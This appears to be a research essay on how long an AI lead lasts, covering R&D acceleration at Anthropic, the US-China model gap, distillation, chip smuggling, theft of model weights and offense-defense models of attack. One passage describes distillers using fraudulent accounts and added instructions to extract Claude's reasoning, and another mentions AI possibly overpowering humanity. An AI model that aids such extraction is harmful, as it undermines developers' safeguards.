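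If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a six-month lead is about a 2.8-fold gap in task length. If it doubles every seven months, the gap is about 1.8-fold. So when the follower's AI can complete ten-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, the leader's can complete tasks of about 28 hours at that rate with four-month doubling, or about 18 hours with seven-month doubling. At a steady four-month doubling time, a company would need a lead of more than two years for a hundredfold gap.

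Even a 2.8-fold gap is hard to interpret as a difference in power. The tasks are mostly programming tasks, and a model that can do a 28-hour job isn't 2.8 times as good at defeating an army as one that can do a 10-hour job. The pace of progress may also change. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a sizable fraction of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can no longer increase that fraction so quickly.

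### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence about the pace of AI progress inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

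The main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test scores. Since October 2025 it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers and not yet by working alone.

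These numbers warrant caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. Staff using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive, but *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

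Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Withholding this information is hoarding in Kokotajlo's sense, whatever the motive. Anthropic also had three unreleased models that it finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate of the acceleration, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7 rather than 1.9, so rivals who judge Anthropic by its released products would probably underestimate both its pace and its lead.

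What a doubled pace does to a lead depends on who else speeds up, and when. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its pace doubles. A year later, the lead could be any of these:

| Who speeds up | Time lead after a year | Capability gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 18 months | 18 |
| The rival too, on reaching the leader's level six months later | 6 months | 12 |
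| Both at once, because the cause is public | 3 months | 6 |

METR examined only Anthropic, so its assessment doesn't show which row applies. Its finding that AI assistance causes most of the acceleration suggests one of the first two rows, provided that companies keep the best AI research assistants to themselves. If everyone can buy similar assistants, the last row is closer to the truth.

Even the doubled pace in the first row is far below the speeds that arguments about short leads depend on. If military technology also advanced twice as fast as before, it would take a lead of 10 to 15 years to match the Gulf War lead. Kokotajlo assumed progress at least ten times faster than in the industrial era, and a six-month lead would match the Gulf War lead only at 40 to 60 times the normal pace. So the case for a decisive lead of a few months depends mostly on a forecast that progress will keep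 accelerating.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Others changed their forecasts sharply, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo then put an even chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, meaning roughly AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

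After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*, the earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and others. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting to a single report.

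Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that AI systems emerging from such a feedback loop could easily overpower humanity. It also quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. If her fears are right, companies a few months behind the leader could face a gap like those in the bottom rows of the doubling-time table, and the forecasts give little idea of how long it would last.

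## How quickly a lead is lost to copying, distillation and theft

A follower can catch up faster by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff, training on the answers of its model, renting the same chips or stealing the model itself. Most attempts to measure how much this shortens a lead focus on Chinese companies, which have trailed American ones since 2023.

### The gaps at the end of 2026

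Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score. American models have held the top score since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the think tank SCSP, estimates that the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and nine in November 2025. American scores rose by about 1.4 points a month between June 2024 and November 2025, so nine points was a little over six months of progress.

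The leading American companies are closer to one another. In Epoch's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150, and all three were released within 23 days at the end of 2025. The four-point gap between first and third is about three months of progress at that pace, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order of the three is doubtful.

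The gap between closed and open-weight models is nearly the same as the gap between America and China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026, Mozilla put the open-weight gap at three to six months in September, and it could now grow to nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best public American model then scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47.

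Estimates differ partly because people date models differently. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online comment from about May 2026, gives an example. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on one index, which suggests a gap of less than two months. But Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, internally when it released Opus 4.6. Counting Mythos, the commenter puts the gap at about six months.

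The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. It is smallest just after the follower releases a model, then grows by a month every month until the follower's next release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up on some benchmarks, but scaling01 doubts that it had. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also reports a small gap, down from 12–14 months to two or three.

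All these figures measure how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now, whereas the time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. If the follower is now where the leader was six months ago, the leader has gained nine points since then, and the follower gains one point a month, the gap measured backward is six months but the time lead is nine months.

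The backward gap has been quite steady. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) already put it at three to six months in May 2025. Progress has sped up since then, so the same number of months now probably means a wider capability gap.

### Published ideas and staff

A follower usually needs less computing power than the leader did to reach a given level, which is called catch-up efficiency. The follower knows that the level can be reached, can use methods that others have published since, and skips the experiments that failed. In a rough example from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek trained R1 with about $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, a tenth of a speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model.

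Data also gets cheaper. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, the leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and for the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Months later, the sellers often offer the same material to everyone for much less. Part of a lag of several months may therefore be the time a follower waits for the price to fall.

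Epoch doubts that these effects can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even a company that learned exactly how a new model works on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving its models meanwhile. American companies can also learn from DeepSeek, which has published several efficiency methods.

Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but most Chinese researchers who work in America stay there. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. She says that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do, and that their researchers have too few chips to try out new ideas. There are important exceptions, such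 as the head of Moonshot, who returned to China from the United States. Counting how many people move may also understate the effect, because one person who knows which of a hundred experiments worked could save a lagging lab a great deal of work.

### Distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. To distil a stronger "teacher" model, a developer sends it a question $x$ and records its answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The developer then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of its own "student" model to make this sum as small as possible:

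$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sum shrinks as the student gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote. If the teacher's written reasoning is 2,000 tokens long, the student gets 2,000 small corrections from one question. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to find the solution itself, and it may learn only whether its final answer was right. If it solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries, it has to write about a hundred attempts to get one success.

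The savings from distillation can be large. Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. But small students can still be much weaker than their teachers. In Epoch's figures for models distilled from R1, the smallest student scored 84 percent on one mathematics test, against R1's 97, but only 34 percent on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 72. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also describes the benefits as very uneven across capabilities. A distilled model may therefore look closer to its teacher on a few popular tests than it is in general use.

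In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from Claude in five months, according to Hindustan Times. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the largest totals: more than 151 million for Alibaba from May to July, 23 million for Moonshot over the same months, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Zhipu in June and July. Anthropic says Alibaba's operators used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding an instruction to every request. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers.

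Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and the company has an interest in them because it campaigns for tighter controls on Chinese access to American chips and models. American agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese firms two days before Anthropic's report, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry says the American government's charges have no basis in fact or law. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* and found that distillation had spread from research into industry. This supports the claim that distillation is common but doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

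Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation. It says early evidence shows that distillers harvest 90 to 99 percent less data, and that the measures might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54 percent of the time and now do so less than 1 percent of the time.

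Even a 99 percent cut in the data collected may leave enough to distil a model. Epoch estimates that it took about four billion tokens to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have taken 100 billion tokens from Claude in an earlier campaign of about 13 million exchanges. If Alibaba's messages were as long, it collected more than a trillion tokens, and 1 percent of that is still almost three times the amount used to distil R1. Messages are less useful for training without the reasoning, but ChinaTalk points out that researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Customers can also still see the actions Claude takes when it writes software, such as editing a file or running a test. Middlemen in China resell access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell the users' conversations as training data. Anthropic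 expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

### Smuggled and rented chips

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much. Most of the difference comes from American chips that China gets despite export controls. It buys some legally, including more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the limits. Smugglers supply others, in one case after replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand.

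Renting chips matters more than smuggling them. American rules have stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but have not stopped those companies from renting them abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding their training data, because sending it over the internet might have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model.

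Enforcement seems to work when governments try it. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. The United States has since tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its next models because it lacked chips.

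### Stealing the weights

A model's weights, its trained parameters, are portable. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about 28 hours to send at ten megabytes a second.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of security against theft. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to stop.

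| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

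RAND's researchers thought level 5 would take years to reach and would need help from government security agencies. Companies disclose little about which level they have reached. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025 to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but it explicitly did not aim to stop state programmes that target the company with new methods or recruit its staff. That is closest to level 3. Anthropic or others may have gone further since, but a determined effort by China or Russia would probably succeed in stealing the model weights of a company at level 3.

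Unlike the other ways of catching up, theft can reach models that the leader has never released, and it closes the gap in a day. The thief still needs chips, much as the Soviet Union still needed uranium after its spies delivered the bomb's design. A country with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run about a sixteenth as many copies, and would start to fall behind again as soon as the leader finished its next model. The benefit would last longer if the stolen model was good enough to do AI research.

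### How far behind China would be without copying

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China was six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. The estimate combines two calculations. Epoch measured an average gap of seven months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the two countries' computing power and concluded that a 16-fold American advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's figure.

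These figures fit a simple rule. If $R$ is the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's, then without any copying

$$\text{lead in months} \approx 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

Each doubling of the ratio adds 3.25 months. By this rule, distillation helps China as much as having four times as many chips would, a comparison made by 80,000 Hours. If China had only the chips it makes itself, the ratio would be about 50 and the lead about 18 months, or about 12 months if distillation helped as much as it does now. Applying the rule that far is risky because it is based on a period when the ratio was smaller.

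The estimate of the value of distillation depends on only a few experiments, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce. Epoch, using some of the same experiments, finds that distillation may cut the computing power needed several-fold, but that the saving is far larger on some tests than on others. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks the gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

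*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation has a smaller effect. It says that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a start, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, which they have to do themselves. It also says that Chinese experts could write the same training data by hand, but labs prefer distillation because it is cheaper. If this is right, something other than distillation must explain how China stays within seven months on a sixteenth of the chips, and the 13-month figure may be too high.

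ChinaTalk thinks the true figure is probably higher than its headline estimate. It would raise its estimate of how much copying helps, because distillation is only one part of copying, and add two months to the present gap to account for models that American companies keep to themselves. With those two months, China would be eight or nine months behind now and 15 or 16 months behind without copying.

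The assumption that Chinese companies would otherwise carry on as before is harder to test. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models in 2026. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports two explanations for the ban. One is fear of the White House. The other is founder Zhang Yiming's view that copying Claude would let the company close the gap but make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader. Zhang admitted that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind. Cutting off distillation would therefore probably lengthen the American lead over a year or two, but over five years it might push more Chinese companies to build what they now copy.

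Zhang's point applies to most kinds of copying. A student that learns only from a teacher's answers can learn nothing more once it matches the teacher, and a follower that waits for datasets to get cheap always gets them late. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. To pass the leader, a follower needs better ideas of its own or more computing power, and Epoch sees no reason to expect that labs with few chips will have ideas faster than labs with many. But overtaking is easier from one month behind than from twelve, and a follower that had caught up by copying could pass the leader if the leader made a mistake or stopped.

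### What lengthens a lead

A company can protect its lead by not selling its best model. Distillers can't query a model they can't access, and a rival may not know it exists. Public comparisons then understate the gap by the leader's release delay minus the follower's. ChinaTalk presents evidence that Chinese labs tend to release models quickly, so nearly all of the American delay adds to America's lead. But the company loses revenue that would pay for its next model, and secrecy doesn't protect against spies or departing employees.

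Export controls work more slowly, and their returns diminish by the rule above. Halving China's computing power lengthens the lead by 3.25 months, and the United States would have to halve it again to gain another 3.25 months. China's own chips will improve, but they are far behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's next AI chip at 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when it runs a finished model. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and less distillation could give democracies "a commanding lead" by 2028. Epoch is more cautious. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is uncertain about the longer run.

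AI that helps with research could matter more than either. Epoch notes that the leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research, so the capability gap could widen even if the gap in chips stayed the same. Followers get some of this help too, through the models the leader sells. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build its training systems and to study new model designs. MiniMax also claims, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. The lead lengthens when the leader uses a better research assistant than the one it sells. A company that keeps its best assistant and its discoveries to itself would be hoarding ideas, as in Kokotajlo's model, with far fewer of them leaking out.

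### How much lead a slowdown needs

The size of the lead has become a political question because many people who want to slow AI down to make it safer fear that China would use the time to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies limit how fast AI advances. But he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first.

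On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people argue for stricter export controls. She asked them how far ahead was far enough, and none had a clear answer. From the policies people propose, she infers that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks the problem is partly psychological. Chinese models have been behind on tests all along, but people keep finding other signs that China is winning, such as its electricity supply or its number of engineers, and most of these would make little difference during a slowdown. If no lead ever feels safe, people will always put getting further ahead before slowing down.

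tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask instead what the gap would become if America slowed down. That depends on how much of China's ability is homegrown and how much comes from American chips, models and data. ChinaTalk's numbers allow a rough answer for the extreme case in which American companies stop completely. If copying kept helping Chinese companies all the way to the frontier, they would get there in about seven months. If they had to manage without it, they would need 13 or 14. At half speed, the lead would last twice as long in each case.

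A limit on computing power would shrink the lead less than a halt would. If American companies gave up half the chips they use to develop AI, then by the same rule the ratio would fall from 16 to 8 and the lead would shrink by 3.25 months, about half the present gap. If they gave up three quarters, distillation could close the rest of the gap. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. It also expects that requiring companies to hold back new models for safety tests would do little harm, because Chinese companies would have to wait for those models too.

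These calculations treat the lead as time a country could use to slow down, as Aschenbrenner did when he allowed for a six-month slowdown. That would probably take a much smaller lead than a decisive strategic advantage would, and the reasoning holds whether or not such an advantage is possible. But the slowdown and the advantage are connected, because the fear of being overtaken is strongest among people who think the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others. Asia Society doubts this because it sees no finish line in AI progress and expects competitors to replicate each advance. If it is right, a country that fell a few months behind during a slowdown could recover.

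Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state has a reason to attack first if it expects a rival's AI to give that rival a decisive advantage, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it. If the United States extended its lead from seven months to 18 so that it could slow down safely, this could look to China just like an attempt to win.

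## How the balance between attack and defense shifts as both sides improve

A lead in AI is worth more when attacking takes fewer resources than defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this offense-defense balance depends partly on how much both sides have already invested, though people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. In their two main models, when attacker and defender increase their investments at the same pace, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. The same gap between a leader and a follower could therefore be dangerous at one stage of AI progress and nearly harmless at another.

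### What the balance measures

Let $A$ be the attacker's investment, $D$ the defender's, and $S$ some measure of how well the attack goes, such as the area of land captured. A contest success function $F$ gives the success an attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

$$E[S] = F(A, D)$$

Garfinkel and Dafoe read the balance off this function in two ways. One is to fix a level of success $S^*$ and find the smallest investment that achieves it:

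$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

A balance of 3:1 comes to one third on this measure, which turns the usual ratio upside down so that a higher number means an easier attack. The other is to fix the ratio of investments, $R^* = D/A$, and ask how well the attacker does:

$$F_{R^*}(D) = F\!\left(\frac{D}{R^*},\, D\right)$$

Both measures can change as $D$ grows, even if the two sides always spend the same amount. Tullock's ratio formula rules this out, because doubling both strengths doesn't change either side's chance of winning. Using the formula for an AI race therefore assumes that only the two sides' relative strength matters, however advanced they both are.

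The balance between attack and defense is separate from which side is stronger. A country with ten times its rival's budget can win even where attacking costs three times as much as defending, and a poor country can lose even where attacking is cheap. The balance is also separate from how much harm an attack does. A nuclear warhead does far more damage than a stolen file, but we can't infer from the damage what it would have cost to stop either one. The advantage of striking first is separate too. Robert Jervis, who wrote the founding article on the subject, counted it as part of the balance, but most later work leaves it out.

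### Breaking through a border

The first model is of a ground invasion, in which an attacker has to get through a defended line.

1. The line has $N$ points where the attacker could strike. The defender doesn't know which ones it will choose, so it spreads its force evenly, with $D/N$ at each.
2. Only a limited force, $M$, can usefully fit at one point. The attacker fills as many points as it can up to this limit.
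3. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker loses $B$ soldiers for every defender at a point, and breaks through only if it has some left.
4. Success is the total force that gets through.

An attacker with enough soldiers to fill $k$ points therefore gets $k(M - BD/N)$ through, or nothing if that number is negative. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with ten points and a two-to-one loss rate, counting as one unit the largest force that fits at a point. With equal forces on both sides, it gives these results:

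| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Units that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the defenders are spread thinly and the attacker can concentrate its forces. As both grow, the defenders fill the line. Once the defender has five units, it can place half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the largest force that can fit there, even if the attacker has ten times as many soldiers overall. A lead in numbers then no longer helps the attacker, but a lead in quality could. If better AI cut the attacker's losses from 2 soldiers per defender to 1.5, a quarter of a unit would get through at every point attacked, and the defender would need 6.7 units to hold the line again.

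This very simple model of war assumes that all the points are alike, no reinforcements arrive, and the defender doesn't know where the attack will come. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the same pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. A far more detailed 1991 model by Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts it.

The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the model reasonably well. Allied deception made the Germans guard many possible landing sites, which let the Allies concentrate on five beaches, one of them nearly as crowded as it could be. With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have held every site they thought plausible, and with much smaller ones, the Allies might have landed too few men to advance, though neither claim can be tested. The example also shows that information can substitute for numbers, because Germany would have needed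 far fewer soldiers had it known where the Allies would land.

### Finding software flaws

The second model is closer to what AI already does. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers and users don't know about. An attacker gains one by finding a flaw that the defenders haven't found, since defenders fix the ones they find. Suppose a system has $N$ flaws, one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. While neither has found everything, the attacker can expect to end up with

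$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N - D}{N}$$

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each unit of effort by either side finds one of them at random. If the defender puts in five units, there is a one in two chance that it has missed any given flaw, so an attacker needs two units to expect one usable flaw. If the defender puts in nine, the chance falls to one in ten and the attacker needs ten units. Above nine, the attacker can expect less than one usable flaw, however much effort it puts in.

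We can also write the result as a share of all flaws. If the attacker finds any given flaw with probability $q_A$ and the defender with probability $q_D$, the share left to exploit is $q_A(1 - q_D)$. This becomes $q(1-q)$ when the two sides are equally good and both find a flaw with probability $q$. The last column of this table assumes a system with 100 flaws.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Share left to exploit | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
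|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9% | over 99.9% |

When both sides are equally capable, the attacker does best if each finds half the flaws. If the attacker reaches 99 percent while the defender stays at 90, the share of flaws left to exploit is ten times what it would be if the defender had kept up. The same nine-point gap matters much less at a lower level. If the attacker finds 59 percent and the defender 50, the share is 29.5 percent, only 1.2 times the 24.2 percent that would be left if both found 59.

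The harm in the bottom row comes almost entirely from the defender's failure to improve. When only the attacker goes from finding 90 percent of flaws to finding 99 percent, the share it can exploit rises from 9 to 9.9 percent. When only the defender improves by that much, the share falls from 9 to 0.9 percent. Near saturation, a country that is ahead therefore gains more by protecting its own systems than by getting better at breaking into others. If the leader finds 99 percent of the flaws in both countries' systems and the follower finds 90 percent, the leader can exploit 9.9 percent of the flaws in the follower's systems, while the follower can exploit 0.9 percent of the flaws in the leader's, an 11-fold difference. If they find 59 and 50 percent, the difference is less than 1.5-fold.

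The danger to the follower fades if the follower keeps improving. Suppose the share of flaws that each side misses falls tenfold every year, and the follower is always a year behind. The leader can exploit 9.9 percent of the follower's flaws in the first year, 1 percent in the second and 0.1 percent in the third. In the third year the follower is still a year behind and about ten times as exposed as the leader. But its chance of having at least one exploitable flaw among 100 has dropped from near certainty to about 10 percent. On this model, a lead in finding flaws is most valuable for a limited period, when the leader has nearly run out of flaws to find and the follower hasn't.

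### Where the pattern should hold

Both models share four features, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that together these are enough to make growth favour attack first and defense later:

- A point that the defender covers fully is safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker will probably outmatch the defender somewhere.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

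Suppose a warship's interceptors each hit their target 70 percent of the time, and the ship fires two at every incoming missile. Then 9 percent of the missiles get through, about one in a salvo of ten and nine in a salvo of a hundred. The ship probably can't saturate the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that very large drone swarms would eventually favour the defender.

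The prediction covers only AI that gives both sides more of what they already have. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, borrow a distinction from the political scientist Samuel Huntington between qualitative and quantitative changes in weapons. Inventing the dreadnought was a qualitative change, while Britain and Germany building more of them was a quantitative one. The effects of a new kind of weapon are harder to foresee because armies discover the right tactics by trial and error. Finding software flaws faster and building bigger drone swarms are quantitative changes, so they expect the effects to be easier to predict. They accept that the largest effect of AI might still come from something nobody has thought of.

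### What the flaw model leaves out

Defenders have to fix the flaws they find, and that can be slow. A hospital may put off an update because it can't switch off its machines, and some old devices never get one. If a defender finds 99 percent of flaws but fixes only 90 percent of those in time, it closes 89 percent of the total. An attacker who also finds 99 percent can then exploit almost 11 percent, compared with 1 percent if the defender had fixed every flaw it found. Better AI for finding flaws hardly helps the defender until the defender can fix them faster.

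The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders' long-run prospects are good only if their tools find flaws faster than programmers create them. AI that writes a great deal of code could make that harder. But a software company can search its own code before releasing it, and attackers usually can't search it until afterwards.

Attackers and defenders may not search for flaws independently either. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws, since the attacker gains nothing from a flaw the defender has already fixed. Automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human experts do, because experts each look in their own way. A 2017 RAND study supported the view that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, though not conclusively, and it concerned the methods of that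 time.

If the better AI finds every flaw the weaker one does and more, the share of flaws an attacker could exploit would be $q_A - q_D$, the share it finds minus the share the defender finds. Only the size of the lead would then matter. An attacker that finds 99 percent of flaws could exploit 9 percent against a defender that finds 90 percent, and so could an attacker that finds 19 percent against a defender that finds 10 percent. A defender whose AI is at least as good as the attacker's would have no flaws left for the attacker to exploit. If searches are independent, a follower can also catch up by running several different tools. Two independent tools that each find 90 percent of flaws find 99 percent between them.

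The attacker may need only one flaw, and the last column of the table shows how much this delays the point at which defenders benefit. When both sides go from finding 50 percent of flaws to finding 90 percent, the number of exploitable flaws falls by nearly two thirds, but an attacker still almost certainly has one. Both sides would have to find about 99.99 percent to bring the chance of even one usable flaw below 1 percent. However, one flaw often isn't enough for a serious attack. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation against Iran's uranium centrifuges, used four zero-days.

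### Defenders who share what they see

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a defender with many ways in to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. He is interested in what he calls signal cross-correlation, the degree to which a warning about one of these helps the defender spot an attack on another. This is different from the two sides finding the same flaws. His measure is a ratio $R$, which says how much an extra unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a break-in, compared with how much an extra unit of the defender's AI lowers it. Above 1, the attacker gains more. Before either side has invested in AI, and if a fixed security team has to split its attention equally between $N$ ways in, this becomes

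$$R = \frac{r N}{1 + \gamma (N - 1)}$$

where $r$ is the ratio for a single way in and $\gamma$ measures the sharing of warnings, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If $r$ is 0.2, the defender has a fivefold advantage on a single front. With ten fronts and no sharing, $R$ is 2 and the attacker has the advantage. With a tenth of full sharing it is about 1.05, and with full sharing it is back to 0.2. A large organisation might therefore gain more from connecting its warning systems than from buying better AI.

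Bono's model also gives a reason to doubt that defenders always win in the end. The attacker's AI does two things in it. It makes attacks stronger, and it makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by learning to avoid detection. Suppose a break-in succeeds 20 percent of the time without AI and both sides invest the same amount $x$. With one set of illustrative numbers, Bono's formula gives

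$$q = \frac{0.2\sqrt{1+x}}{0.2\sqrt{1+x} + 0.8\left(1 + \frac{2x}{1+x}\right)}$$

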